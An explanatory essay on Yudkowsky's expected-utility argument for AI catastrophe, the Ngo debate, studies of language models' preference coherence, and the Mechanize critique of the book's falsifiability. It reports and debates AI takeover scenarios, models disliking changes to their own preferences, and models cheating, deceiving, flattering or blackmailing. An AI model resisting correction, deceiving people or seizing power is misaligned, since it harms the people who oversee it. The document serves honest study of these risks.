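Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that AI far more capable than people will probably kill everyone, and part of his argument draws on expected utility theory, a mathematical account of consistent choice. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned him about the theory in a series of long online chats. Ngo wanted to know which successful predictions it had made, and Yudkowsky thought this was mostly the wrong question. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated, and MIRI published the transcripts.

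### Expected utility and the money pump

Expected utility theory describes how an agent, which may be a person or a machine, chooses between uncertain options. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and rates an option by weighting those numbers by their probabilities:

expected utility = Σ (probability × utility)

A gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4.

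John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent behaves as if it were doing this calculation whenever its preferences meet four conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes these conditions and tests language models on them. Completeness means the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if it ranks B between A and C, it considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same extra possibility into two options does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

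The usual argument for obeying such conditions is that an agent who breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose Ann prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with the apple and pays to swap it for the cherry, then the cherry for the banana, then the banana for the apple. She now has the apple again and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the way to understand utility might be to work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from agents whose choices seem to violate the theory.

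The argument has gaps as a prediction about machines. Ann loses money only if somebody keeps offering her swaps, and she could protect herself by refusing to take back a fruit she has already given up. Consistency also doesn't limit what an agent wants. A robot that opens and closes a drawer all day is maximising expected utility if its utility function scores that behaviour highest. Yudkowsky therefore needs the further claim that capable AI will try to bring about results in the wider world.

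### Why Yudkowsky expects dangerous goals

When Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked, on 5 and 8 September, Yudkowsky described solving hard problems as a kind of search for actions whose predicted results score highly. He called this "consequentialism", a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory of that name. A person can find food in different environments by doing quite different things, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that something in the person is, in effect, searching for movements that end in food.

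Yudkowsky thinks this kind of search is hard to confine to safe subjects. An AI trained to drive red cars can nearly drive blue ones too, because the two tasks are almost the same. Similarly, he expects an AI that can invent new technology to be close to one that can take over the world, even if nobody trained it for that.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses a summary of the argument written by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. According to the summary, developers will keep improving AI until it can make plans that would change the whole world. Such plans need consequentialist reasoning, because a plan that doesn't foresee obstacles soon fails. Training selects AI that gets impressive results, but it doesn't determine which goals the AI will use its reasoning to pursue. For most goals, an AI can achieve more by surviving and gaining power, and people would not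 survive the outcome. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to present this as Yudkowsky's main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He also wanted the conclusion worded as what to expect by default.

Ngo doubted that intelligence necessarily comes with the pursuit of goals. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could do some reasoning but hardly pursued any goals. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, but developers could train AI mainly on mathematics or on answering questions. Such an AI might become an excellent scientist well before it was any good at seizing power, and could then help people learn to control its successors.

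Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that AI of this kind would not become good enough at research to save anyone. Shah, in his own exchange with Yudkowsky, agreed that consequentialist reasoning was the frightening part, but saw a reasonable chance that AI would aim it at an acceptable goal without much special effort. He also expected shallow patterns to deepen gradually, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. So someone could accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and still doubt that AI will act on coherent preferences over long periods, or that those preferences will be bad for people.

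### Ngo's demand and Yudkowsky's replies

On 14 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained people to run around the savanna, yet they had also gone to the Moon. Ngo answered that he was asking for successful predictions. He said that when a theory fits the known data beautifully, people easily overestimate how strongly the data support it, and that testing falsifiable predictions seems to be about the only reliable protection. He also expected a deep theory to be useful where nobody had thought of applying it, so the wide reach that the previous section described as a theoretical virtue should lead to surprising successes.

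Yudkowsky thought expected utility theory's successes were so familiar that people no longer noticed them. He compared them to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. That counts as a prediction even though it sounds obvious, because if evolution had not shaped the mind, people might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. It also predicts that someone who loses a source of income to a new regulation will look for a way around it.

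Familiar facts can be strong evidence for a theory, but how strong depends on the rival theory. Everyday life refutes the theory that people have no lasting desires. Ngo's worry, though, was that good abstractions become messy in the real world, and a natural rival based on that worry is that minds run on habits, instincts and rules that resemble expected utility maximisation in ordinary situations and depart from it in unusual ones. Both this rival and expected utility theory predict that people will look for ways round regulations, so seeing them do so barely favours either theory (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

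Departures from the theory are more informative, and the evidence for them in people is mixed. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many people's choices between large gambles violate the independence condition. However, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, summarise research that found gross violations of transitivity to be rare once the researchers allowed for random error.

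Expected utility theory is also easy to fit to behaviour afterwards, because a theorist who is free to say what an agent values can make almost any choice fit. Ngo imagined an agent that passes up money because of its sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that honour might itself be a way of steering towards some result. Perhaps it is, but Hitchcock and Sober's point about overfitting applies to explanations fitted afterwards, and it favours Ngo's request for predictions made in advance.

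Yudkowsky's second reply was that the world doesn't contain enough data for the test Ngo wanted. We have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, and we have already seen what both did. People who refuse to reason from these examples, he said, end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. But with so few examples, it seemed to Ngo a serious omission that nobody had used a theory of intelligent agency to predict anything new about either one.

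Ngo gave numbers, addition and probability as examples of deep theories that had led to successful new predictions. For probability, he cited the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many random quantities behave. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every useful algorithm built on expected utility as a success for that theory, such as those that decide when to stop searching and accept an offer. But he thought such a claim was too easy to make and not very relevant to what happens inside an AGI, which seems right.

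Yudkowsky also said that he adjusts his confidence when he has only a theory that accounts for known facts, and that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would have just told people that their machine can't work. But when Ngo pressed him, he put the chance of an unexpected development saving humanity below 10%. Much of that pessimism came from his belief that people would be too unprepared to use such a development, so not all of it depends on utility theory. Even so, it is hard to see how two familiar examples could support much confidence about a third kind of mind that works differently from both.

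Yudkowsky's third reply was that critics ask for advance predictions selectively. Ngo had brought up an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that argues for a more gradual arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky said that much of the essay explains why its theories needn't match even the known pace of human evolution, and he sarcastically imagined Ngo being shocked by this, implying that Ngo hadn't held Christiano to the same standard. The complaint is fair, but it only counts against confidence in Christiano's view and doesn't make Yudkowsky's more probable.

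### Wentworth's bacteria and Shimi's question

After MIRI published the transcript, John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agency, proposed a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Bacteria need several resources, including energy, amino acids and membrane lipids, and they can often convert one into another and back. A bacterium that kept converting the same resources back and forth would waste energy, much as Ann loses her cents.

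Wentworth predicted that researchers could assign a value to each substance in a bacterium such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. For example, if A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, the cell should turn A into B only when the reaction also yields something else worth at least 2, such as energy. To bring in probability, he also predicted that the value of a stored resource such as fat should be a consistently weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might meet next. He had seen no experimental results on either point, so he offered both as advance predictions.

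Adam Shimi, another commenter, asked what could show the theory was wrong. Wentworth had said that if a cell broke the pattern, researchers would probably discover that it was spending resources on something useful they hadn't understood. Shimi said this sounded as though no result would count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this explanation was also a prediction. If biologists investigated such an anomaly and found nothing new, it would be "a very big strike" against expected utility theory. Another commenter compared this to thermodynamics, where a physicist who sees an engine that seems too efficient first looks for a hidden source of energy.

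The fallback makes the theory testable, provided that someone limits how long to keep looking. We would still learn little about AI from a success. Wentworth acknowledged that the prediction amounts to saying that organisms don't waste resources, and any biologist who thinks natural selection works against waste would expect roughly the same. Shimi's further point matters more for the dispute. He argued that expected utility theory could be correct mathematics and still be a poor description of the AI that people actually build, just as addition is never false but is the wrong tool for operations where the order matters. A third commenter answered that critics should then name the difference between AI and the theory's assumptions, and show that it undermines the conclusion. That is reasonable, but anyone who applies the theory to a new kind of system also needs to give reasons for thinking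 it fits.

### What happened to the 2008 debate

Ngo saw a precedent in a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Yudkowsky argued that this process could very quickly give an AI overwhelming power. Hanson distrusted the argument because it used new abstractions. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should try to understand unfamiliar things with theories that have already worked on familiar ones. He preferred to analyze AI progress with the economics of growth.

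Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw how AI would progress. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected that developers would have to train AI separately for many subjects, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler in design than even Yudkowsky had thought necessary, and more general. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Hanson's rule about tested theories is sensible, but it didn't prevent his mistake here, because a theory that works for past economies can still fail when applied to something new.

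But developers got this progress by training large neural networks with enormous computing power, so it didn't come from AI redesigning itself either. Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky had relied too much on an elegant abstraction. Yudkowsky thought his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. He said he had focused on the most interesting way for AI to advance, and on the argument best suited to answering Hanson, and so had missed a duller way for Hanson to be wrong. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AGI would improve itself rapidly if people lost control of it.

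Ngo replied that the original argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would happen first to make self-improvement less relevant, and that the argument was incorrect with that premise included. Yudkowsky agreed that such premises should be stated. Ngo thought that the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the same premise, and that another surprise in AI could make the premise false. Yudkowsky accepted that there might well be another surprise, but said that counting on a helpful one was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches. Both points seem correct, because the possibility of an unknown surprise is a reason to be less certain of extinction, but we can't rely on it to prevent extinction.

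In a later talk that autumn, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his view of the future didn't imply that he should be able to make them. He credited "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 showed.

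### Scoring the statements of 2021

The talks nevertheless contain several statements about AI that can be compared with the situation in December 2026.

| Statement | Hedge | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. | In November 2021 he suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess". | Wrong as first worded. Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several US cities. |
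| Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay on its earlier trend until the world ends. | No single principle forbids a boom, and five years of one would be a pleasant surprise. | Holds so far. |
| Yudkowsky thought that adding layers to GPT-3 would not be enough to produce AGI. | He called it a "current suspicion". | Hard to score, because developers also changed how they train models. |
| Yudkowsky thought that developers would find designs better able to use extra computing power before they reached general intelligence. | He said "plausibly". | Right. |
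| Ngo claimed that AI would do scientific research better than a "village idiot" before it became AGI. | He offered to use someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead. | Right, unless today's AI already counts as AGI. |
| Yudkowsky could imagine humanlike anime companions online before the end. | He called it a science-fiction scenario that would not surprise him. | Right. xAI released one in 2025. |

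Few of these results help decide between the two men's theories. Someone who expected slow progress in AI would also have predicted ordinary GDP growth. Yudkowsky's remark about self-driving cars was largely about regulators, whom he expected to be slower than AI. He had also said that he wouldn't be surprised if the world ended before such cars reached the mass market, a claim that almost no outcome could disprove.

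Yudkowsky's best prediction was about computing power. Ngo had objected that it was difficult to improve a neural network's performance by giving it more computation while it runs. Yudkowsky replied that, for that reason, somebody would probably invent a design without this limitation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes reasoning models that now lack it. Developers train them to work through long chains of thought before answering, and they do better when they can reason for longer. This is some evidence that Yudkowsky understands how AI develops, but he didn't derive the prediction from expected utility theory.

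The statements about science are more relevant to the dispute. Ngo thought it would be surprising if the limits of narrow AI fell exactly in the small gap between people of low ability and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence wouldn't match even the less able people, though he said he hadn't thought much about this question. He also said that a future GPT might debate an economics professor competently by repeating points from the internet and still be unable to do science.

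AI systems built on language models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of AI research. Yudkowsky suspected that science and general intelligence would arrive together, so he was wrong if these systems lack general intelligence. Neither he nor Ngo had defined general intelligence precisely enough to settle whether they do. The progress in mathematics does not refute Yudkowsky's wider view either, because he said in 2021 that AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by relying on shallow patterns and a great deal of search.

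### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Yudkowsky derived one advance prediction from expected utility theory. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and multiply those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly". In response, Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

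Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a test of something similar. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

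P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If the formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, a single utility scale describes the language model well.

The fit improved as language models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle like Ann's, whereas coin-flipping would produce cycles in 25%. The central requirement of expected utility theory is that a gamble's utility equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, and more capable models' choices came closer to meeting it. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

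These results support Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable AI would make more coherent choices, and a critic in 2021 might well have predicted something else. They are weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which is roughly what Yudkowsky feared, but they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues say that the results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

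Later studies found that the preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model say it was indifferent, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, the main findings about nationality did not replicate. In a separate test, they gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than answers typically differ between countries. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Rewording the scenario moved some models' choices by over 20 percentage points but hardly affected others.

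Even with the wording fixed, one scale of utilities may not be enough to describe a model's preferences. Suppose a model's choices come from a single ranking plus independent random noise. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this in seven models on four tasks and found violations that such noise could not explain. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

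Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's answers better by assuming that it switches between several consistent rankings. They suggest that the model has absorbed the conflicting values of many authors. That may explain its answers to moral dilemmas, but the researchers also needed several rankings to explain some models' answers about which of two cities has more people. In those cases the model may not know which city is larger.

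Other tests had similarly mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly satisfied the basic conditions of utility theory, but favoured options in certain positions on the list. They did worst on the requirement that a new option should not change the relative appeal of the existing ones. Ford and colleagues had six models estimate what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The difference between what the customer would pay for two items should equal the payment that makes the customer indifferent to swapping them, but the models' answers were too inconsistent to fit any single set of dollar values. This inconsistency matters to a company that wants AI to shop for its customers, but it is weaker evidence about what the AI itself would pursue, since the models were judging somebody else's preferences.

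### Do models act on their preferences?

An AI's stated preferences matter to Yudkowsky's argument only if they guide what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether they do. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the earlier procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other.

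Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached, so consequences had some influence. This may be because developers had trained the models not to help with harm.

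The result shows that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are not linked to behaviour, at least in short writing tasks. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that a model has little reason to believe in an imaginary sponsor. More importantly, Yudkowsky's prediction was about how a trained system divides resources between plans when it is solving hard problems. A model could have no interest in parrots or foreign policy and still weigh probabilities and outcomes carefully while fixing a program. Neither *Utility Engineering* nor the replies to it measured how models choose between plans when solving such problems.

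Hägele and colleagues came closer by studying how models fail at difficult tasks. An archer whose arrows all land a metre to the left is biased, while one whose arrows land all over the field has high variance. Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors in the same way:

error = bias² + variance

They measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. They collected at least 30 attempts per question from three commercial models and the open Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

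The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were again more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to keep moving towards it reliably.

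Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures of AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against expecting AI to stay coherent automatically over the long plans in Yudkowsky's scenario. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If one model has a total error of 40, with 20 of it variance, and a better model has a total error of 10, with 8 of it variance, the better model's incoherence is 80% rather than 50%, even though its variance is lower. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, and giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. An AI that can check and correct its own work might therefore stay coherent for much longer.

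The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* also had clear targets, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Hägele and colleagues don't think the training objectives for these tasks differed much from what people wanted. When an objective does differ from what people want, the researchers expect that difference to account for most of the remaining error as AI improves, because a more capable system will come closer to doing exactly what its training rewarded.

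## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the charge that its argument cannot be tested

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its central claim, quoted in a Lawfare review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Two months later the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, replied that the theory behind this claim can't be tested.

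### The argument in seven premises

The book relies heavily on parables and invented stories, but its argument can be reduced to roughly seven premises, listed here with the main support for each.

1. People dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and machines could have much more of it. (Observation for the first half, theory for the second, since no known law of physics reserves intelligence for brains.)
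2. Developers grow AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands in detail how the result works. (Observation.)
3. An AI that learns to succeed at hard tasks will steer persistently towards goals. (Theory, of the kind that Ngo disputed.)
4. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers had in mind. (Analogy with evolution, plus some misbehaviour by current models.)
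5. A superintelligence pursuing almost any such goal would leave no room for people. (Theory.)
6. It would win a conflict with humanity. (Theory, plus an analogy with games.)
7. Developers can't safely test their methods on an AI that is able to take over, so the methods have to work the first time. (Theory, plus analogies with engineering.)

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is just below 50%. The premises probably aren't independent, and disaster could also come some other way. Even so, anyone who is nearly certain of the conclusion because of this argument has to be nearly certain of every premise.

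Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet few people want as many children as possible. People invented birth control, and there are no long queues to donate to sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares set out this analogy on a page of the book's website about why training may not produce the intended goals. They also mention an online poll, which they warn readers not to take too seriously. It asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents said no, although this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children, since a person has 46 chromosomes.

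Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that doesn't depend on evolution. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approval. Developers reward what the AI does, and any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much more capable AI.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had already argued that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it is strong enough. Developers can learn from their mistakes only Before, but their methods have to work After. A page on the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob can be trusted as dictator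 of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

A developer could try to fool a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one clever enough to see through it. A theory of how AI thinks might connect the two, but nobody could test that theory in the conditions that matter without taking the risk. They compare the situation to Newton's physics, which made very accurate predictions but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The few early signs that the theory was flawed were small, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

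Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, adds cases from engineering. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so no further correction could reach the lander. NASA also lost the Mars Observer probe after an eleven-month flight, probably because leaking vapours had slowly built up in its fuel lines and then exploded. NASA understood the physics very well and had tested the equipment on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood that physics.

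These examples show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book also describes accidents and leaves out the reactors and spaceships that worked.

### The Mechanize essay

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier AI, and they find none in the book. They don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. By their count, the chapter on why AI will have the wrong goals contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and over 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable AI to behave well, and then declared each surprise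 compatible with their theory. Ngo had also complained about missing predictions, but Barnett and colleagues go further and accuse the theory's defenders of making it fit whatever happens.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that the brain learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think it is more like the learning inside one person's brain, and upbringing predicts fairly well what people come to value. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

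This difference makes evolution rather weak evidence about AI, and even some pessimists don't rely on it. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, will be hard, but lists the evolution analogy among its disagreements with Yudkowsky. Finer control over the connections still doesn't solve the problem of the barn, because developers choose the adjustments by looking at behaviour. The comparison with upbringing also has limits. S.K. points out in a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong that it fails for extramarital sex, which people have even where everyone condemns it. And children start with human instincts, which an AI lacks.

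The essay's last main objection is that developers can make AI safer by trial and error, as engineers did with cars and planes by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI used this method to make its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any theoretical breakthrough. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between Before and After. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it can sometimes resist people but people can still find and correct problems.

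Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument by saying that gradual change may not leave enough time to learn. For example, the German army entered France one battalion after another in 1940, and France still fell before it could rebuild its defences in the right place. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that experiments on weaker AI are useful. Christiano had accused him of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything from earlier failures. A reader defending Yudkowsky in the comments on *Irretrievability* said he had always been asking whether people would learn enough.

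Sam Marks, another researcher whose earlier criticism came up there, replied that he expects work with weaker AI to change the probability of catastrophe substantially. Such work includes safety research, stronger defences in the wider world, and getting the AI itself to help. Another commenter said this was a disagreement about quantity and that Yudkowsky's post had no argument that could settle it. That seems right. A lost space probe shows that a system can pass its tests and then fail, but not how much of what researchers learn about one AI model will hold for its successors.

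### Whether the argument can be tested

The book's central claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. Other parts of the argument are untested only because nobody has done the work. Researchers could train the same model several times from different random starting points and check whether it ends up with the same goals, or test whether a safety method that works on one generation of models works unchanged on the next. Tom Reed describes a planned research programme, Resolution, that will use scaled-down experiments and mathematical models to study problems that arise only above human level. It might show that one family of algorithms fails when it meets a particular obstacle while another works.

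The claim that an AI able to take over would do so can be tested directly only once such an AI exists, and nobody would survive to record a positive result. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about superintelligence. This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't make the theory false. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, whose writer is optimistic about alignment, says the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable but may still be right. If two theories make the same predictions until the catastrophe, no earlier observation can support one over the other, as with the many-worlds and collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics.

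The charge therefore counts most against the book's confidence. Moving from a 10% chance of extinction to 95% takes more than seven bits of evidence, and a disputed analogy with evolution can't provide many of them. One defence is that outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. In its *Book Review*, the newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose win anyone can predict without knowing which moves he will make. But we trust that prediction because Carlsen has beaten so many strong players, and no superintelligence has a record against humanity.

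The absence of a disaster so far can count against the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only if the theory allowed for one by now. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more rewards, nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't support this picture.

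Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the next ten rungs of a ladder will explode, with each rung equally likely. After five safe rungs, that probability falls to 33%, because a harmless ladder would always produce five safe rungs, while a ladder with an explosive rung would do so only half the time. But the risk from the next rung rises from 5% at the start to almost 7%, because fewer rungs remain on which the explosion could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that none of the rungs so far could have exploded, since no AI has yet been able to take over. On that assumption, the safe record is not evidence either way.

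### The Duhem-Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody can test a theory in isolation. To get a prediction, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

In the nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew of every planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Some tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way and searched for a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

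Barnett and colleagues say that the book's theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But that prediction also assumes that current models can make such plans, see a real chance of success and can't hide what they are doing. S.K. rejects the assumption about success, because no known model could survive without people or take over from them. Barnett and colleagues answer this sort of defence by comparing it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everybody, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, since the coworker could poison people today and doesn't, whereas no AI has yet had a real opportunity to take over. Models do have many opportunities to cause smaller harms, and what they do with those is some evidence of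 what they would do with a larger one.

Giving up an assumption is more convincing when it leads to a new prediction, as it did with Neptune. If models behave well mainly because they have little to gain from rebelling, serious misbehaviour should become more common as they gain power and get better at telling tests from real use. If it becomes rarer, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the models have learned to hide it. They would then need to explain what evidence of concealment researchers should be able to find.

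### Why both sides claim the same findings

Barnett and colleagues think that AI largely becomes what developers train it to be, and that faults will show up early enough to fix. They also expect the most plausible future risks to have direct precedents in existing systems. Their theory is easier to test before a catastrophe than the book's. A dangerous new kind of failure with no precedent would count against it, and so would a safety method that worked for years and then suddenly failed on a more capable model. The record is encouraging so far, but it comes entirely from AI that couldn't take over, so their expectation about the first AI that can is as untested as the book's.

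Until then the two theories overlap so much that each side can explain most of the same findings.

| Finding | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models are helpful to most users. | Developers trained them to appear friendly, whatever their goals are. | Training mostly works. |
| Models sometimes cheat, deceive or flatter people. | Strange goals show through in unusual situations. | These are human failings, and they are rare. |
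| Odd prompts can make models ignore their rules. | More capable AI will also meet conditions unlike its training. | Nobody has reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to trip it up. |
| Developers fix faults after release. | A fix for weak AI may fail on strong AI. | Trial and error can keep working. |

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour that they say is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human. S.K. replies that some models have developed fixations that hardly any person would have. If antisemitism and blackmail count as signs of human drives, the theory of human drives rules out very little, though the theory of alien drives is at least as flexible. An AI with the drives of a human dictator wouldn't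 be safe anyway. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It says that AI with alien motives might be reliable enough in practice, but that relying on this in AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

Bayes' rule prevents anyone from counting every possible result as support for a theory. Suppose serious misbehaviour was 90% likely if AI has alien drives and 60% likely if it doesn't. Observing misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 1.5. A clean record would have been 10% likely with alien drives and 40% likely without them, so it would have cut the odds to a quarter of their previous value. Anyone who counts misbehaviour in favour of the theory must therefore accept that a clean record would have counted against it, and more strongly in this example. Likewise, optimists who treat good behaviour as support must accept misbehaviour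 as evidence against their view. Neither the book's website nor the Mechanize essay gives probabilities like these, so each side can decide afterwards how surprising a result was.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The saying is sound as a rule about probability. A claim that starts at a probability of one in a thousand needs about ten bits of evidence to reach 50%, while one that starts at one in five needs only two. But people still have to agree on the starting probability.

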